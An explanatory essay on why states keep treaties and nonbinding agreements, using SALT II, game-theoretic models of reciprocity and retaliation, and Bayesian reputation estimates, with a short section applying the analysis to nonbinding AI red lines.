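# Reputation-Based Compliance and the Choice of Soft Law over Treaties

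## Promises between states that no court enforces

Reputation-based compliance is the idea that states keep their agreements because breaking one makes other states less willing to accept their next promise. It belongs to the rational-choice study of international law, which treats a state as an actor that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its choices. The idea matters because little else enforces international agreements. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no bailiffs to enforce its judgments. Governments nonetheless conclude agreements on tariffs, fisheries, extradition and nuclear weapons, and they mostly comply with them. They also conclude many texts that they expressly declare nonbinding, and they often keep those too.

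### Treaties and soft law

A treaty, also called hard law, is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, defines one as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", without mentioning intention. The definition applies to an agreement "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, a pact or an exchange of letters can qualify.

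Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that the definition of a treaty is circular. A treaty is an agreement governed by international law, but the usual authority on what counts as international law, the founding statute of the International Court of Justice, includes treaties in its list of sources. Lawyers avoid this problem by asking whether the states intended the text to bind them. If they did, it is a treaty. That test works well for agreements between heads of state or cabinet ministers, who generally make the status plain. But lower-ranking officials write most agreements, with less time and less care, and they sometimes use the vocabulary of obligation in a text that they mean to be nonbinding.

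Soft law consists of texts in which states make promises or state rules without intending to create a legal obligation. Examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Basel Accords on bank regulation. Some lawyers dislike the term. Prosper Weil, whom Guzman and Meyer quote, thought such texts "simply not law at all". Other writers use "soft" to mean vague, so that a treaty with vague duties would count as soft law. Guzman and Meyer concede that no definition is objectively correct, but they define soft law by whether it is binding, and there is a good reason to follow them. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observes that agreements differ in more than legal form. Some demand large changes of policy while others ratify what states already do, and some set up bodies to monitor performance while others provide for no review. The Framework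 Convention on Climate Change, for example, is a treaty but is quite vague. If we include vagueness in the definition of soft law, we can no longer ask whether bindingness makes a difference of its own.

Guzman and Meyer place commitments on a continuum of bindingness, from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. Soft law lies in between and gradually gives way to political positions as commitments weaken. They cite SALT II, the second strategic arms limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a hard case.

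Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have capped each side's strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles that carry several warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never took it up again. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the agreement, Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Ronald Reagan, who did not want to ratify the treaty, renewed the arrangement in 1982.

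A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has only a limited legal duty, which is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. On Guzman and Meyer's reading, even that duty lapsed for SALT II once the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not seek ratification. The two sides were left with a text they had negotiated as law and a conditional public statement from each that it would follow that text. Guzman and Meyer use the case to show why it is hard to draw a sharp line between soft law and mere politics, since the text supports the first label and the refusal to ratify supports the second.

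SALT II bound neither superpower, but for roughly six years both observed its limits on nuclear forces, though far from perfectly. Reagan accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985 of violating what he called its political commitment, but still extended American restraint. In December 1985, *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the United States was obeying the agreement "as if it were law". Reagan ended the policy on 26 May 1986, by which time the treaty would have expired even if both sides had ratified it.

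### Two puzzles

SALT II raises both of the questions that theorists in this field study. The first is why a self-interested state keeps a promise that no court can enforce. The second is why governments often deliberately choose a weaker form of commitment, when weak enforcement between states would seem to give them reason to choose the strongest one available.

States commonly make final agreements that have no legal force. Guzman and Meyer show how odd this is by comparing states with firms. Firms do sign nonbinding letters of intent, but mostly as a step toward a final agreement. It would be surprising, they write, to see General Motors settle for a legally unenforceable document with its major suppliers. The economic theory of contract explains why. Parties who bargain freely look for the terms that create the largest joint gain, and once they have found them, each wants the deal to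 be enforceable in court so that it can safely rely on the other.

The same puzzle arises with treaties, because states tend to leave out devices that would make their promises more credible. The Genocide Convention, for example, has no formal monitoring system. Most treaties provide no sanctions, and those that do, such as the agreements of the World Trade Organization, usually aim only to stop a violation, not to punish past ones. States that choose a nonbinding text take this reluctance a step further.

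### Why a promise needs something behind it

Game theorists model the first puzzle as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, have agreed to cap their missile launchers, and each must decide whether to keep the cap or break it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
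|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the cap** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by breaking the cap whether B keeps it (5 rather than 3) or breaks it (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B. A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, so both break the cap and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

A promise can change the payoffs if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a state that breaks its word loses 3 elsewhere, whatever the other side has done. Breaking the cap against a partner who keeps it now yields 2 instead of 5, which is worse than the 3 for keeping it. Breaking it against a partner who also breaks it yields −2, which is worse than the 0 for keeping it. Both states therefore keep the cap. In this example, any penalty above 2 would be enough. Most of the theory concerns where such a penalty could come from, and the usual candidates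 are reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

The same table sharpens the second puzzle, which is why any state would choose a nonbinding text. If a treaty carries a penalty of 3 and a nonbinding text a penalty of only 1, a state that breaks the cap while its partner keeps to it gets a payoff of 4 under the nonbinding text, and the agreement fails.

Many agreements do not have this structure. Once the Olympic committee has named a host city, no other city gains by staging rival games, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. Theorists call this a coordination game. Scholars disagree about how much of international law resembles it and how much resembles the game in the table, largely because they interpret the record of compliance differently.

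### What a high compliance rate can hide

States' record of compliance looks good. The American international lawyer Louis Henkin remarked that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all of the time. A group of scholars around Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, often called the managerial school, built a theory on similar findings and held that enforcement had played little part in this success. They argued that states mostly fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions have changed. They recommended advice, money and transparency, and thought punishment did more harm than good. If they are right, the first puzzle is much smaller than the table suggests.

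Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding that states usually comply with treaties but reject the inference that enforcement matters little. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a richer district, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has ignored the difficulty of the music, since an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler. States can likewise choose commitments that are easy to keep, because they write the treaties they will later have to obey, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

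An agreement's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and SALT II was shallow. It required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 percent between signing and 1985, and its total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The limits were close to what both militaries were planning anyway. Six years of restraint under a nonbinding text is therefore weaker evidence that such texts restrain states than it first appears.

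The evidence from Downs and colleagues is also limited. Strongly enforced agreements are too rare for them to correlate depth with enforcement across many agreements, so they argue from cases. Some cases fit well. In world trade and European integration, enforcement grew stronger as commitments grew deeper. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which specialists regard as the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time, also suffered the most violations; one Japanese battleship, the *Yamato*, was 95 percent heavier than announced. The nuclear and conventional arms agreements from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they cut arsenals steeply without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the agreements. That is a fair point, but it also means that these cases cannot count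 for either side.

Compliance and effectiveness should be measured separately. Compliance is conduct that matches an agreement's terms, whether or not the agreement caused it. Effectiveness, as Raustiala (2000) uses the word in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, is the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at about the level that the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper (the Soviet Union, it later emerged, had falsified its figures), and the quotas changed almost nothing. Russia could comply even more easily with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, explains that the protocol measured cuts from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made enormous reductions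 when it ratified, for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

A rule can also change behavior even when it is often broken. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet the limit slows them down. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the opening months, though many of those motorists were visitors from other states. Meyer suspects that much international law works this way, particularly human rights treaties, which a government may join knowing that it will fall short and hoping that the gap will put pressure on its successors. Measuring a rule's effect requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without it, and nobody observes the latter directly.

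### Where the theorists stand

Four positions recur in the literature. Guzman holds that international law works by making violations costly, above all to reputation, and that a treaty simply puts more reputation at stake than a nonbinding text. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), argue that international law is a product of state self-interest and has little power to make states act against it. Charles Lipson, a political scientist, stresses that nonbinding agreements are easier to conclude, partly because they escape ratification. Raustiala treats legal form as one design choice among several and expects domestic campaigners to push governments towards treaties. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), he likens Guzman's idea of a treaty to a promise on special red paper, which everyone takes to mean that the signatory is really serious,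 and agrees that this is right "to some degree".

### Nonbinding AI red lines

An AI red line is a stated prohibition on a specific AI behaviour or use that those who draw the line consider unacceptable. For example, a government might pledge never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, or a developer might pledge never to release a model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon. The line is nonbinding when those who draw it do not intend to create a legal obligation. For governments, a nonbinding line falls between a treaty and a speech on Guzman and Meyer's continuum. A company cannot conclude a treaty, and its nearest equivalent is a public commitment that it writes itself and can usually change.

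The first puzzle arises wherever a state or company would gain by crossing the line. One that holds back while its rivals do not is like the player who gets 0 in the table, and it may struggle to find out what its rivals are doing. Both superpowers planned to verify SALT II by photographing missile silos from satellites, which cannot show what a model does inside a data centre. The second puzzle arises because those who call for red lines usually describe the dangers as extreme, which would seem to warrant the most serious form of promise available. The depth of a pledge matters here as well. Everyone will comply with a pledge never to do something that nobody was planning to do, so the first hard evidence about it will come when somebody has a reason to break it.

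## Reciprocity and retaliation

While SALT II lasted, each superpower made its restraint depend on the other's. Reciprocity in this sense means ending one's own compliance because the other side has stopped complying. It requires no court or special clause, but it works only if the states expect to deal with each other again. The two states in the launcher table met only once, so neither could lose anything later by breaking the cap.

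### How repeated dealing makes compliance pay

Suppose instead that the two states face the same choice every year, with no known final year. The payoffs are invented for illustration. Each year, a state gets 5 if both comply and 8 if it cheats while the other complies. Both start out complying, and each stops for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. From then on, both get 0 every year.

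Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much a state cares about later rounds. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff in the next period is worth now. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 5 next year is worth 4 today, and the same payoff a year later is worth 3.2. A state that always complies can therefore expect

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ),

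which comes to 25 when δ is 0.8. If the other side always detects cheating at once, a cheater gets 8 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Compliance pays if 5/(1 − δ) is at least 8, which means that δ must be at least 3/8.

The threat to stop cooperating has to be believable, and in this example it is. Once cooperation has ended, a state that complied alone would bear the burdens of the agreement and get nothing back, so neither side wants to resume alone. It also matters that the relationship has no known final year. If both states knew that 2030 was the last year, both would cheat in 2030, because no retaliation could follow. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain ending does less damage, since a one-in-ten chance each year that the relationship will end only lowers δ by a tenth.

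### When cheating is hard to see

Real violations often go unnoticed for a while. Let q be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any given round. If it misses the cheating, it goes on complying, and the cheater faces the same choice again in the next round. Call the value of cheating for as long as it goes unnoticed V. The cheater gets 8 now and, with probability 1 − q, gets V again one round later:

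V = 8 + δ(1 − q)V, so V = 8/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Compliance pays if 5/(1 − δ) is at least as large as 8/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Multiplying out gives 5(1 − δ + δq) ≥ 8(1 − δ), and then 5δq ≥ 3(1 − δ), so that

q ≥ 3(1 − δ)/(5δ).

| Discount factor δ | Lowest chance of detection per round at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |

The more a state values future benefits, the less monitoring an agreement needs. At a discount factor of 0.8, the agreement holds even if cheating would go undetected for almost seven rounds on average. At 0.5, it holds only if the other side catches cheating more often than not. Governments that expect to leave office soon may have discount factors closer to 0.5 than to 0.8.

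The payoff from cheating matters as much as patience. If it is 16 instead of 8, the detection rate needed to deter cheating at a discount factor of 0.8 rises from 0.15 to 0.55. Once it exceeds 25, the total value of complying forever, even certain detection does not deter cheating. Reciprocity therefore only weakly supports a ban on anything that would give the cheater a decisive advantage.

False accusations also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Suppose a compliant state faces a 5 percent risk each round that its partner wrongly concludes it cheated and quits. Compliance is then worth about 20.8 instead of 25, and the required detection rate rises from 0.15 to 0.23. So a monitoring system that catches more cheats by accepting weaker evidence may not help.

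This matters for prohibitions whose violations are hard to observe. An exporter notices a new tariff when the first shipment reaches the border, so q is close to 1 and trade rules can survive among fairly impatient governments. For conduct inside a laboratory or a data centre, q may be close to 0, and a rule needs inspection, very patient parties, or some penalty in addition to the end of cooperation.

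### Two neighbours and a shared river

Reciprocity works best between two parties who can each hurt the other in the same way. Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, under which the United States and Canada manage the rivers and lakes along their border. They credit its long success to each side knowing that if it refused to comply, the other would refuse too.

According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-US boundary waters treaty*, each country keeps exclusive control over the use and diversion of the waters on its own side, so each can harm the other by acting within its own territory. In Montana, a canal takes water out of the St. Mary River, which otherwise flows north into Alberta. Further west, the harm runs from Canada to the United States. Montana Public Radio's *Report details cross-border water pollution from Canadian coal mines* (2026) covers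 a draft study that found 27 pollutants above water quality standards in a watershed that carries runoff from British Columbia's mines downstream.

The treaty's record doesn't look much like the game, in which one detected breach ends all cooperation. On the St. Mary and Milk rivers, the two countries do not always receive the amounts of water that the treaty and a 1921 order call for, officials told a public meeting in August 2026 (KBZK, *Montana residents weigh in as St. Mary-Milk River study nears completion*). Neither country responded by cutting off the other. They set up a joint study board under the International Joint Commission, a permanent body with three members from each side, and the board spent five years working on better canals and accounting.

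The Commission can also attach binding conditions to some dams and diversions and appoint a board to oversee them, so the treaty does not depend only on the threat of retaliation. Guzman and Meyer use the case as an illustration and do not try to separate these influences.

### Where reciprocity fails

Reciprocity gives no protection if one party's interests change. A government may sign an agreement that suits it and find ten years later that it would be better off without it, even if the other side also withdrew, so the threat of withdrawal no longer deters it. The Boundary Waters Treaty between the United States and Canada may soon be a test case. Either country can leave it on one year's notice, and Dempsey (2026), in *O Canada*, a blog post on the breakdown of trade talks between the two countries, worries that Washington might withdraw from the treaty or ignore it. That is one observer's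 fear, but it shows how a trade dispute could change what the treaty is worth to one side.

Reciprocity is a worse fit for human rights agreements. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, forbids governments to punish people under criminal laws passed after the act. If one member violates this rule, it makes no sense for the others to respond by doing the same to their own citizens. They have reasons to respect the right apart from the covenant, and the violator would hardly care if they stopped.

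Large environmental agreements fail for a different reason. Suppose a small country breaks a treaty that protects the atmosphere. If the other members all started polluting again in response, they would damage the air they breathe to punish a breach they may scarcely notice. They can't withhold clean air from the violator alone. Clean air is a public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Reciprocity is a poor way to protect such goods because the punishment falls on everyone.

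Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner go further and doubt that treaties can solve any genuine prisoner's dilemma among many states. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their book, responds with the example of world trade, which Goldsmith and Posner agree is such a dilemma. In trade rounds, a government may concede more to country A than A concedes in return, because it also gains from concessions that B and C have made. The most-favoured-nation rule helps by extending a concession made to one member to all of them. Concessions between any two countries need not be equal as long as each country gains overall.

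Guzman's example refutes the sweeping version of the claim. I doubt it applies to climate or fisheries, because a state can raise a tariff against one country's goods alone but can't confine a warmer atmosphere to one country.

### Retaliation and who pays for it

Reciprocity can at most take away a cheater's gains from cooperation. If that isn't enough to deter cheating, the other side can add a punishment. In the same repeated game, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a detection chance of 0.3, compliance is worth 10 and cheating about 12.3, so the agreement fails. If the victim also imposes a penalty of 10 in the round after it detects the cheating, the value of cheating falls to 10 and the agreement just holds.

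Retaliation punishes a breach but also harms the state imposing it. A government that puts tariffs on a violator's goods makes those goods more expensive for its own importers. Once the breach has happened, the victim may therefore prefer not to retaliate, and a violator who foresees this has little to fear.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has detailed rules that keep retaliation mild. If a member breaks the rules and does not correct the breach, the injured member can, under certain conditions, suspend concessions it had granted, usually by raising tariffs. WTO dispute rules require the suspension to be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm done by the breach. If an illegal trade barrier costs a neighbour $100 million a year, the neighbour may withdraw benefits worth $100 million a year until the barrier is removed, but it can't retaliate for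 earlier losses. A government that removes the barrier in time faces no retaliation, and one that values the protected industry at more than $100 million a year can keep the barrier and accept the tariffs.

When an agreement has many member states, all of them gain if somebody punishes a violator, but only those who impose sanctions bear the burden, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. In *The rational enforcement of international law*, Thompson (2009) calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and argues that rational-choice writers, including Guzman, dismiss retaliation too quickly.

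His model has a potential violator, a powerful state that might punish it, and a third state that stands for the rest of the world. The powerful state compares the harm it suffers from the violation with the material losses it would suffer from imposing sanctions. If the third state regards the sanctions as bullying and opposes them, the powerful state also suffers political harm. If, for example, the violation does 4 units of harm to the powerful state, sanctions do 2, and foreign opposition does another 3, the powerful state will punish the violator if it expects support (4 against 2) but not if it expects opposition (4 against 5). The potential violator knows this, so it complies only if it expects sanctions that would hurt it more than compliance would.

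Thompson then lists reasons why a state may gain more than it loses by punishing a violation. A very large state may benefit so much from a rule that it will enforce the rule alone. It may also want a reputation for toughness, or face pressure from industries that the violation has hurt. International institutions can make punishment politically easier by establishing that a violation occurred. When the United States led the reversal of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with UN Security Council backing, other states contributed money and supplies.

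He also rightly notes that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the sanctions we observe come disproportionately from threats that had failed. But this makes his own view hard to test, and he gives no data on how often his model's conditions hold. Even if he is right, enforcement will depend on the interests of powerful states, and a breach that does them little harm will go unpunished unless they have some other reason to act.

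### Punishments that treaties leave out

If punishment is sometimes necessary, one would expect negotiators to write it into their treaties. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) checked a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found punishment provisions in 77, or 33 percent. The share was 46 percent for economic agreements and 44 percent for human rights, but only 17 percent for security and 9 percent for the environment. She counted a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment provision, so these figures show what treaties contain, not how often anyone is penalized.

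Koremenos then estimated which agreements should have such provisions, given the problems their members faced. Strong incentives to cheat raised the probability of a punishment provision by about 30 percentage points on average. Agreements between two states were about 20 points less likely to have one, as expected if reciprocity works better in pairs. Difficulty in observing behaviour had no statistically clear effect. Koremenos thinks states deal with that problem better through provisions for sharing information, which in the repeated game would raise q instead of the penalty.

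Fourteen agreements had no punishment provision, although Koremenos's model put the probability of one at 50 percent or more. Half were human rights agreements, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Koremenos argues that in such cases states may have deliberately left punishment informal so that they could decide later how to respond. In the published version, *What's left out and why?* (2013), these agreements tended to have members with very different political regimes and very unequal military power. Dissimilar governments find it hard to agree on a scale of penalties in advance, and strong states prefer not to be constrained.

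Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has no formal punishment provision despite the obvious temptation to cheat, but the Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. The convention against the financing of terrorism also lacks such a provision, and she points to a Security Council resolution that in effect enforces it.

These examples show that a treaty without a punishment clause can still be backed by punishment, but not that this is usual. A missing clause is consistent with states expecting to punish informally or having no intention of punishing anyone, and the second explanation is at least as plausible for the human rights agreements. Koremenos herself cites Beth Simmons's work on another possibility, that local campaigners and courts use these treaties to pressure their own governments, so foreign punishment matters less.

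### Why reciprocity cannot explain soft law

Guzman and Meyer reject the argument that reciprocity explains why states use nonbinding texts. According to that argument, if each side complies only because the other does, the formality of a treaty adds nothing, and the parties might as well save themselves the trouble. Guzman and Meyer reply that reciprocity works just as well with a treaty, since the payoffs, the discount factor and the chance of detection in the repeated game are the same whatever the legal status of the text.

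The Canadian border illustrates the point. The Boundary Waters Treaty binds both countries, while many of the International Joint Commission's recommendations bind neither, and yet both governments have historically accepted those too, according to Montana Public Radio. (A commission with equal numbers from each side may well avoid recommending what either government would refuse.)

Reciprocity thus gives states no reason to prefer either treaties or soft law. Since a treaty is the more serious promise, it is still unclear why states would ever choose soft law. The explanation has to involve consequences of violation that vary with the form of the promise. Retaliation could be part of it, since it leaves both sides worse off and states may want to limit that loss, but Guzman and Meyer rely mainly on reputation.

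## How states gain and lose a reputation for keeping promises

A state's reputation for compliance is other states' estimate, based on its past conduct, of how likely it is to keep its commitments. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, a reply to Goldsmith and Posner, treats it as other governments' belief about a state's willingness to obey international law. A state therefore doesn't control its own reputation, which may be better with some governments than with others.

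### What a good reputation buys

A promise is worth more when it comes from a state that others trust. Suppose state A offers to stop subsidising its steel mills if state B lowers a tariff, and an end to the subsidies would be worth 100 to B. If B thinks A is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the offer is worth 90 to B, and B will concede up to that much in return. If B thinks A is only 50 percent likely to keep its word, it will concede no more than 50. A gets less for the same promise, even though B isn't trying to punish it.

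Concern for its reputation gives a state a reason to keep its promises, but this reason is stronger for some states. Guzman points out that a state with many negotiations ahead of it benefits from a good reputation in each one, so it will sometimes keep a promise that an equally trusted state with fewer ahead would break.

Thompson credits the idea to economists and to the political scientist Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) explained how self-interested states can cooperate. Keohane and his colleagues wrote about regimes, the loose sets of rules and institutions that states build around an issue. Guzman later applied the argument specifically to law, both treaties and custom.

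In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argued that treaties exist, by long-standing convention, to make promises more credible by "staking national reputation on their adherence". He compares reputation to a performance bond, the deposit that a builder forfeits if the work isn't finished. A state with a bad name has little reputation to lose, so its partners will want other guarantees, or a deal that benefits them immediately, like the pact in which Hitler and Stalin divided Eastern Europe.

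Lipson also treats reputation as an investment. A government that cares about the future gives up short-term gains to build a good name, while one that cares little about it can profit by using up the trust it has. He found that nineteenth-century governments tended to settle old defaults when they were considering seeking new loans, which is when a good name was worth most to them. Lenders who refuse to lend again until they are repaid are also using bargaining power, so the example isn't only about reputation.

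### Why reputation can work among many states

Retaliation is weaker in agreements with many members because each member would rather leave it to the others, a problem called the sanctioners' dilemma. Reputation avoids this problem. If one of fifty members breaks a fisheries treaty, each of the other forty-nine can trust the violator less without having to stop complying or impose tariffs. This does them no harm, and each has its own reason to do it, since a state that ignored the breach would risk giving up too much in return for the violator's next promise.

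The violator's loss also grows with the number of states watching. In *How International Law Works* (2008), the book Thompson reviews, Guzman finds that reciprocity and retaliation are weak in large agreements and concludes that "what remains is a reputational concern".

Rachel Brewster, a lawyer and political scientist, explains that reputational accounts of compliance appeal to rational-choice theorists because reputational concerns, if strong enough, can make almost any agreement worth keeping. Scholars disagree about whether they are strong enough. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) think the effects are weaker and more complicated than is usually assumed.

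### What other states already expected

Keeping a promise doesn't always improve a state's reputation. Guzman imagines a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both would keep it, and nobody would trust either of them more. Breaking a promise doesn't always damage a state's reputation either. If a government fails to carry out an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its inspectors, other states learn nothing about its willingness to keep promises.

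A state's reputation changes when it does something other states didn't expect, given how tempted it was to break its promise. Guzman measures this temptation by what the state would give up by complying, not counting any effect on its reputation. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it would give up no more than some amount X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y. The table uses invented values of 10 for X and 4 for Y.

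| Sacrifice needed to comply | Good reputation, complies | Good reputation, breaks the promise | Bad reputation, complies | Bad reputation, breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No change | Loss | No change | Loss |
| 7 | No change | Loss | Gain | No change |
| 15 | Gain | No change | Gain | No change |

A state that others distrust can improve its reputation by making a sacrifice of 7 to keep a promise, while a trusted state would get no credit for doing the same. Breaking the promise in those circumstances would hurt a trusted state's reputation but not a distrusted state's, because others already expected the distrusted state to break it.

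The bottom row implies that reputation may not hold states to their most important promises. When the temptation is large enough, every state will give in, and other states know this, so giving in does not damage a state's reputation. Guzman accepts this limit, describing reputation as one of several influences, which decides the outcome only when the others are nearly balanced. He expects law to fail more often in national security than in trade.

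Guzman applies the same reasoning to treaties that have outlived their purpose. If nobody expects a state to honour an obsolete treaty, breaking it does not harm the state's reputation. If a treaty has lost only part of its relevance, as some commitments between NATO members may have after the Soviet Union collapsed, breaking it does less harm than it once would have. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with the legal doctrine that all obligations are equally binding.

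### How far one breach lowers the estimate

Guzman's simple version assumes that other states know exactly how much a state would give up by complying, and that they expect either compliance or a breach. Real governments are less sure, so a breach changes their estimate of the state's reliability gradually. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change. The numbers in the example below are invented.

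Suppose states are either reliable or unreliable, and observers think a certain state is 70 percent likely to be reliable. When tempted to break a treaty, reliable states do so 5 percent of the time and unreliable states 40 percent of the time. Among 1,000 such states, all tempted, 35 of the 700 reliable ones and 120 of the 300 unreliable ones would break the treaty. Since 35 of the 155 violators are reliable, observers who see a breach should lower their estimate from 70 percent to 35/155, or about 23 percent.

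How far the estimate falls depends on how many times more often unreliable states break treaties than reliable ones do, which here is eight times. The estimate would fall just as far if the rates were 1 percent for reliable states and 8 percent for unreliable ones.

A state's reputation improves much less when it keeps the treaty than it suffers when it breaks it. Of the 1,000 states, 665 reliable and 180 unreliable ones comply, so the estimated chance that a complying state is reliable rises only from 70 percent to 665/845, or about 79 percent. Compliance is weak evidence of reliability because unreliable states also comply most of the time. After a single breach, a state would have to keep its word on five similar occasions to bring the estimate back above 70 percent.

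### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The estimate falls to 23 percent only if observers are certain that the state broke its promise without good reason.

When an obligation is unclear, it can be hard to tell whether a state has broken it. Lipson describes informal accords between American and Israeli intelligence agencies, beginning with a secret agreement in 1951, meant to regulate their spying on each other. Both sides expected some spying to continue, and the accords left it uncertain how much was too much. Running a paid agent inside the other country's intelligence services was clearly worse than discreet information-gathering, but much conduct fell between the two. The 1975 border agreement between Iraq and Iran, by contrast, called their frontiers "inviolable, permanent and final". When Saddam Hussein later declared it null and void, nobody could attribute this to a difference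 of interpretation. Lipson thinks that such a step makes it almost impossible for a state to conclude useful agreements on its other borders.

In the worked example, suppose that observers think the state is equally likely to have broken the treaty or complied with it. Their estimate should then be the average of 23 and 79 percent, or about 51 percent. A vague text therefore protects violators but also casts some suspicion on states that complied.

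A breach damages a state's reputation only if other states learn of it and believe what they hear, whereas reciprocity requires only that the injured partner discover it. When Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II, Moscow denied the charges and accused the United States of violations of its own. Governments without spy satellites had to decide which superpower to believe.

How much observers can learn about a state from a breach depends partly on how burdensome compliance was and what excuse the state offers. An excuse helps if it describes circumstances in which a reliable state would probably have broken the promise too. If 90 percent of reliable states and 95 percent of unreliable ones would neglect an environmental treaty during a civil war, such a breach would lower the estimated probability that the state is reliable only from 70 to 69 percent. An excuse that any government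 could make at any time does not help, because unreliable states would use it just as readily as reliable ones.

Reagan prepared an excuse of the stronger kind. In June 1985, almost a year before he abandoned the SALT II limits, he accused the Soviet Union of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, the SS-X-25, and said that the United States reserved the right to respond in proportion. Because the American promise had always depended on Soviet restraint, only governments that believed the Soviet denials had reason to see the end of American compliance as a broken promise.

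### Why breaking a nonbinding promise costs less

Guzman and Meyer believe that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a nonbinding text does, and the worked example shows one way this could happen.

Suppose the text is nonbinding and everyone treats it as a weaker commitment. Reliable states now break it 20 percent of the time and unreliable ones 45 percent. Of the 1,000 states, 140 reliable and 135 unreliable states break the promise, so the estimated chance that a state that breaks it is reliable is 140/275, or about 51 percent.

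| | Treaty | Nonbinding text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable states that break it | 5% | 20% |
| Unreliable states that break it | 40% | 45% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 70% |
| Estimate after a breach | 23% | 51% |
| Estimate after compliance | 79% | 77% |

Breaking the soft promise damages a state's reputation less than breaking a treaty, because observers learn less from it. Unreliable states break such promises only a little more than twice as often as reliable ones, so a breach could easily have come from either. But a second breach lowers the estimated chance that the state is reliable to about 32 percent, and a third lowers it to about 17 percent, which is below the estimate after one broken treaty.

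These estimates can be turned into a price. Suppose that, from next year on, the state negotiates one treaty a year, and that its promise in each is worth 100 to the other side if kept. The other side will pay 100 times the chance that the state complies, which is 95 percent if it is reliable and 60 percent if it isn't. After keeping the original treaty, the state can get about 87.5 for each new promise. After breaking it, the state can get only about 67.9. With a discount factor of 0.8, a loss of 19.6 every year is worth about 79 today. If the original promise was nonbinding, the same calculation gives about 37. A government that could gain 50 by breaking its word would therefore keep the treaty but break the nonbinding promise. (Both figures are too high for a state that can later repair its reputation.)

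The example doesn't prove that breaking a soft promise damages a state's reputation less than breaking a treaty, since that result follows from the assumption that reliable states take soft promises less seriously. If reliable states broke nonbinding texts as rarely as treaties, and unreliable states broke both equally often, breaking either would do the same damage.

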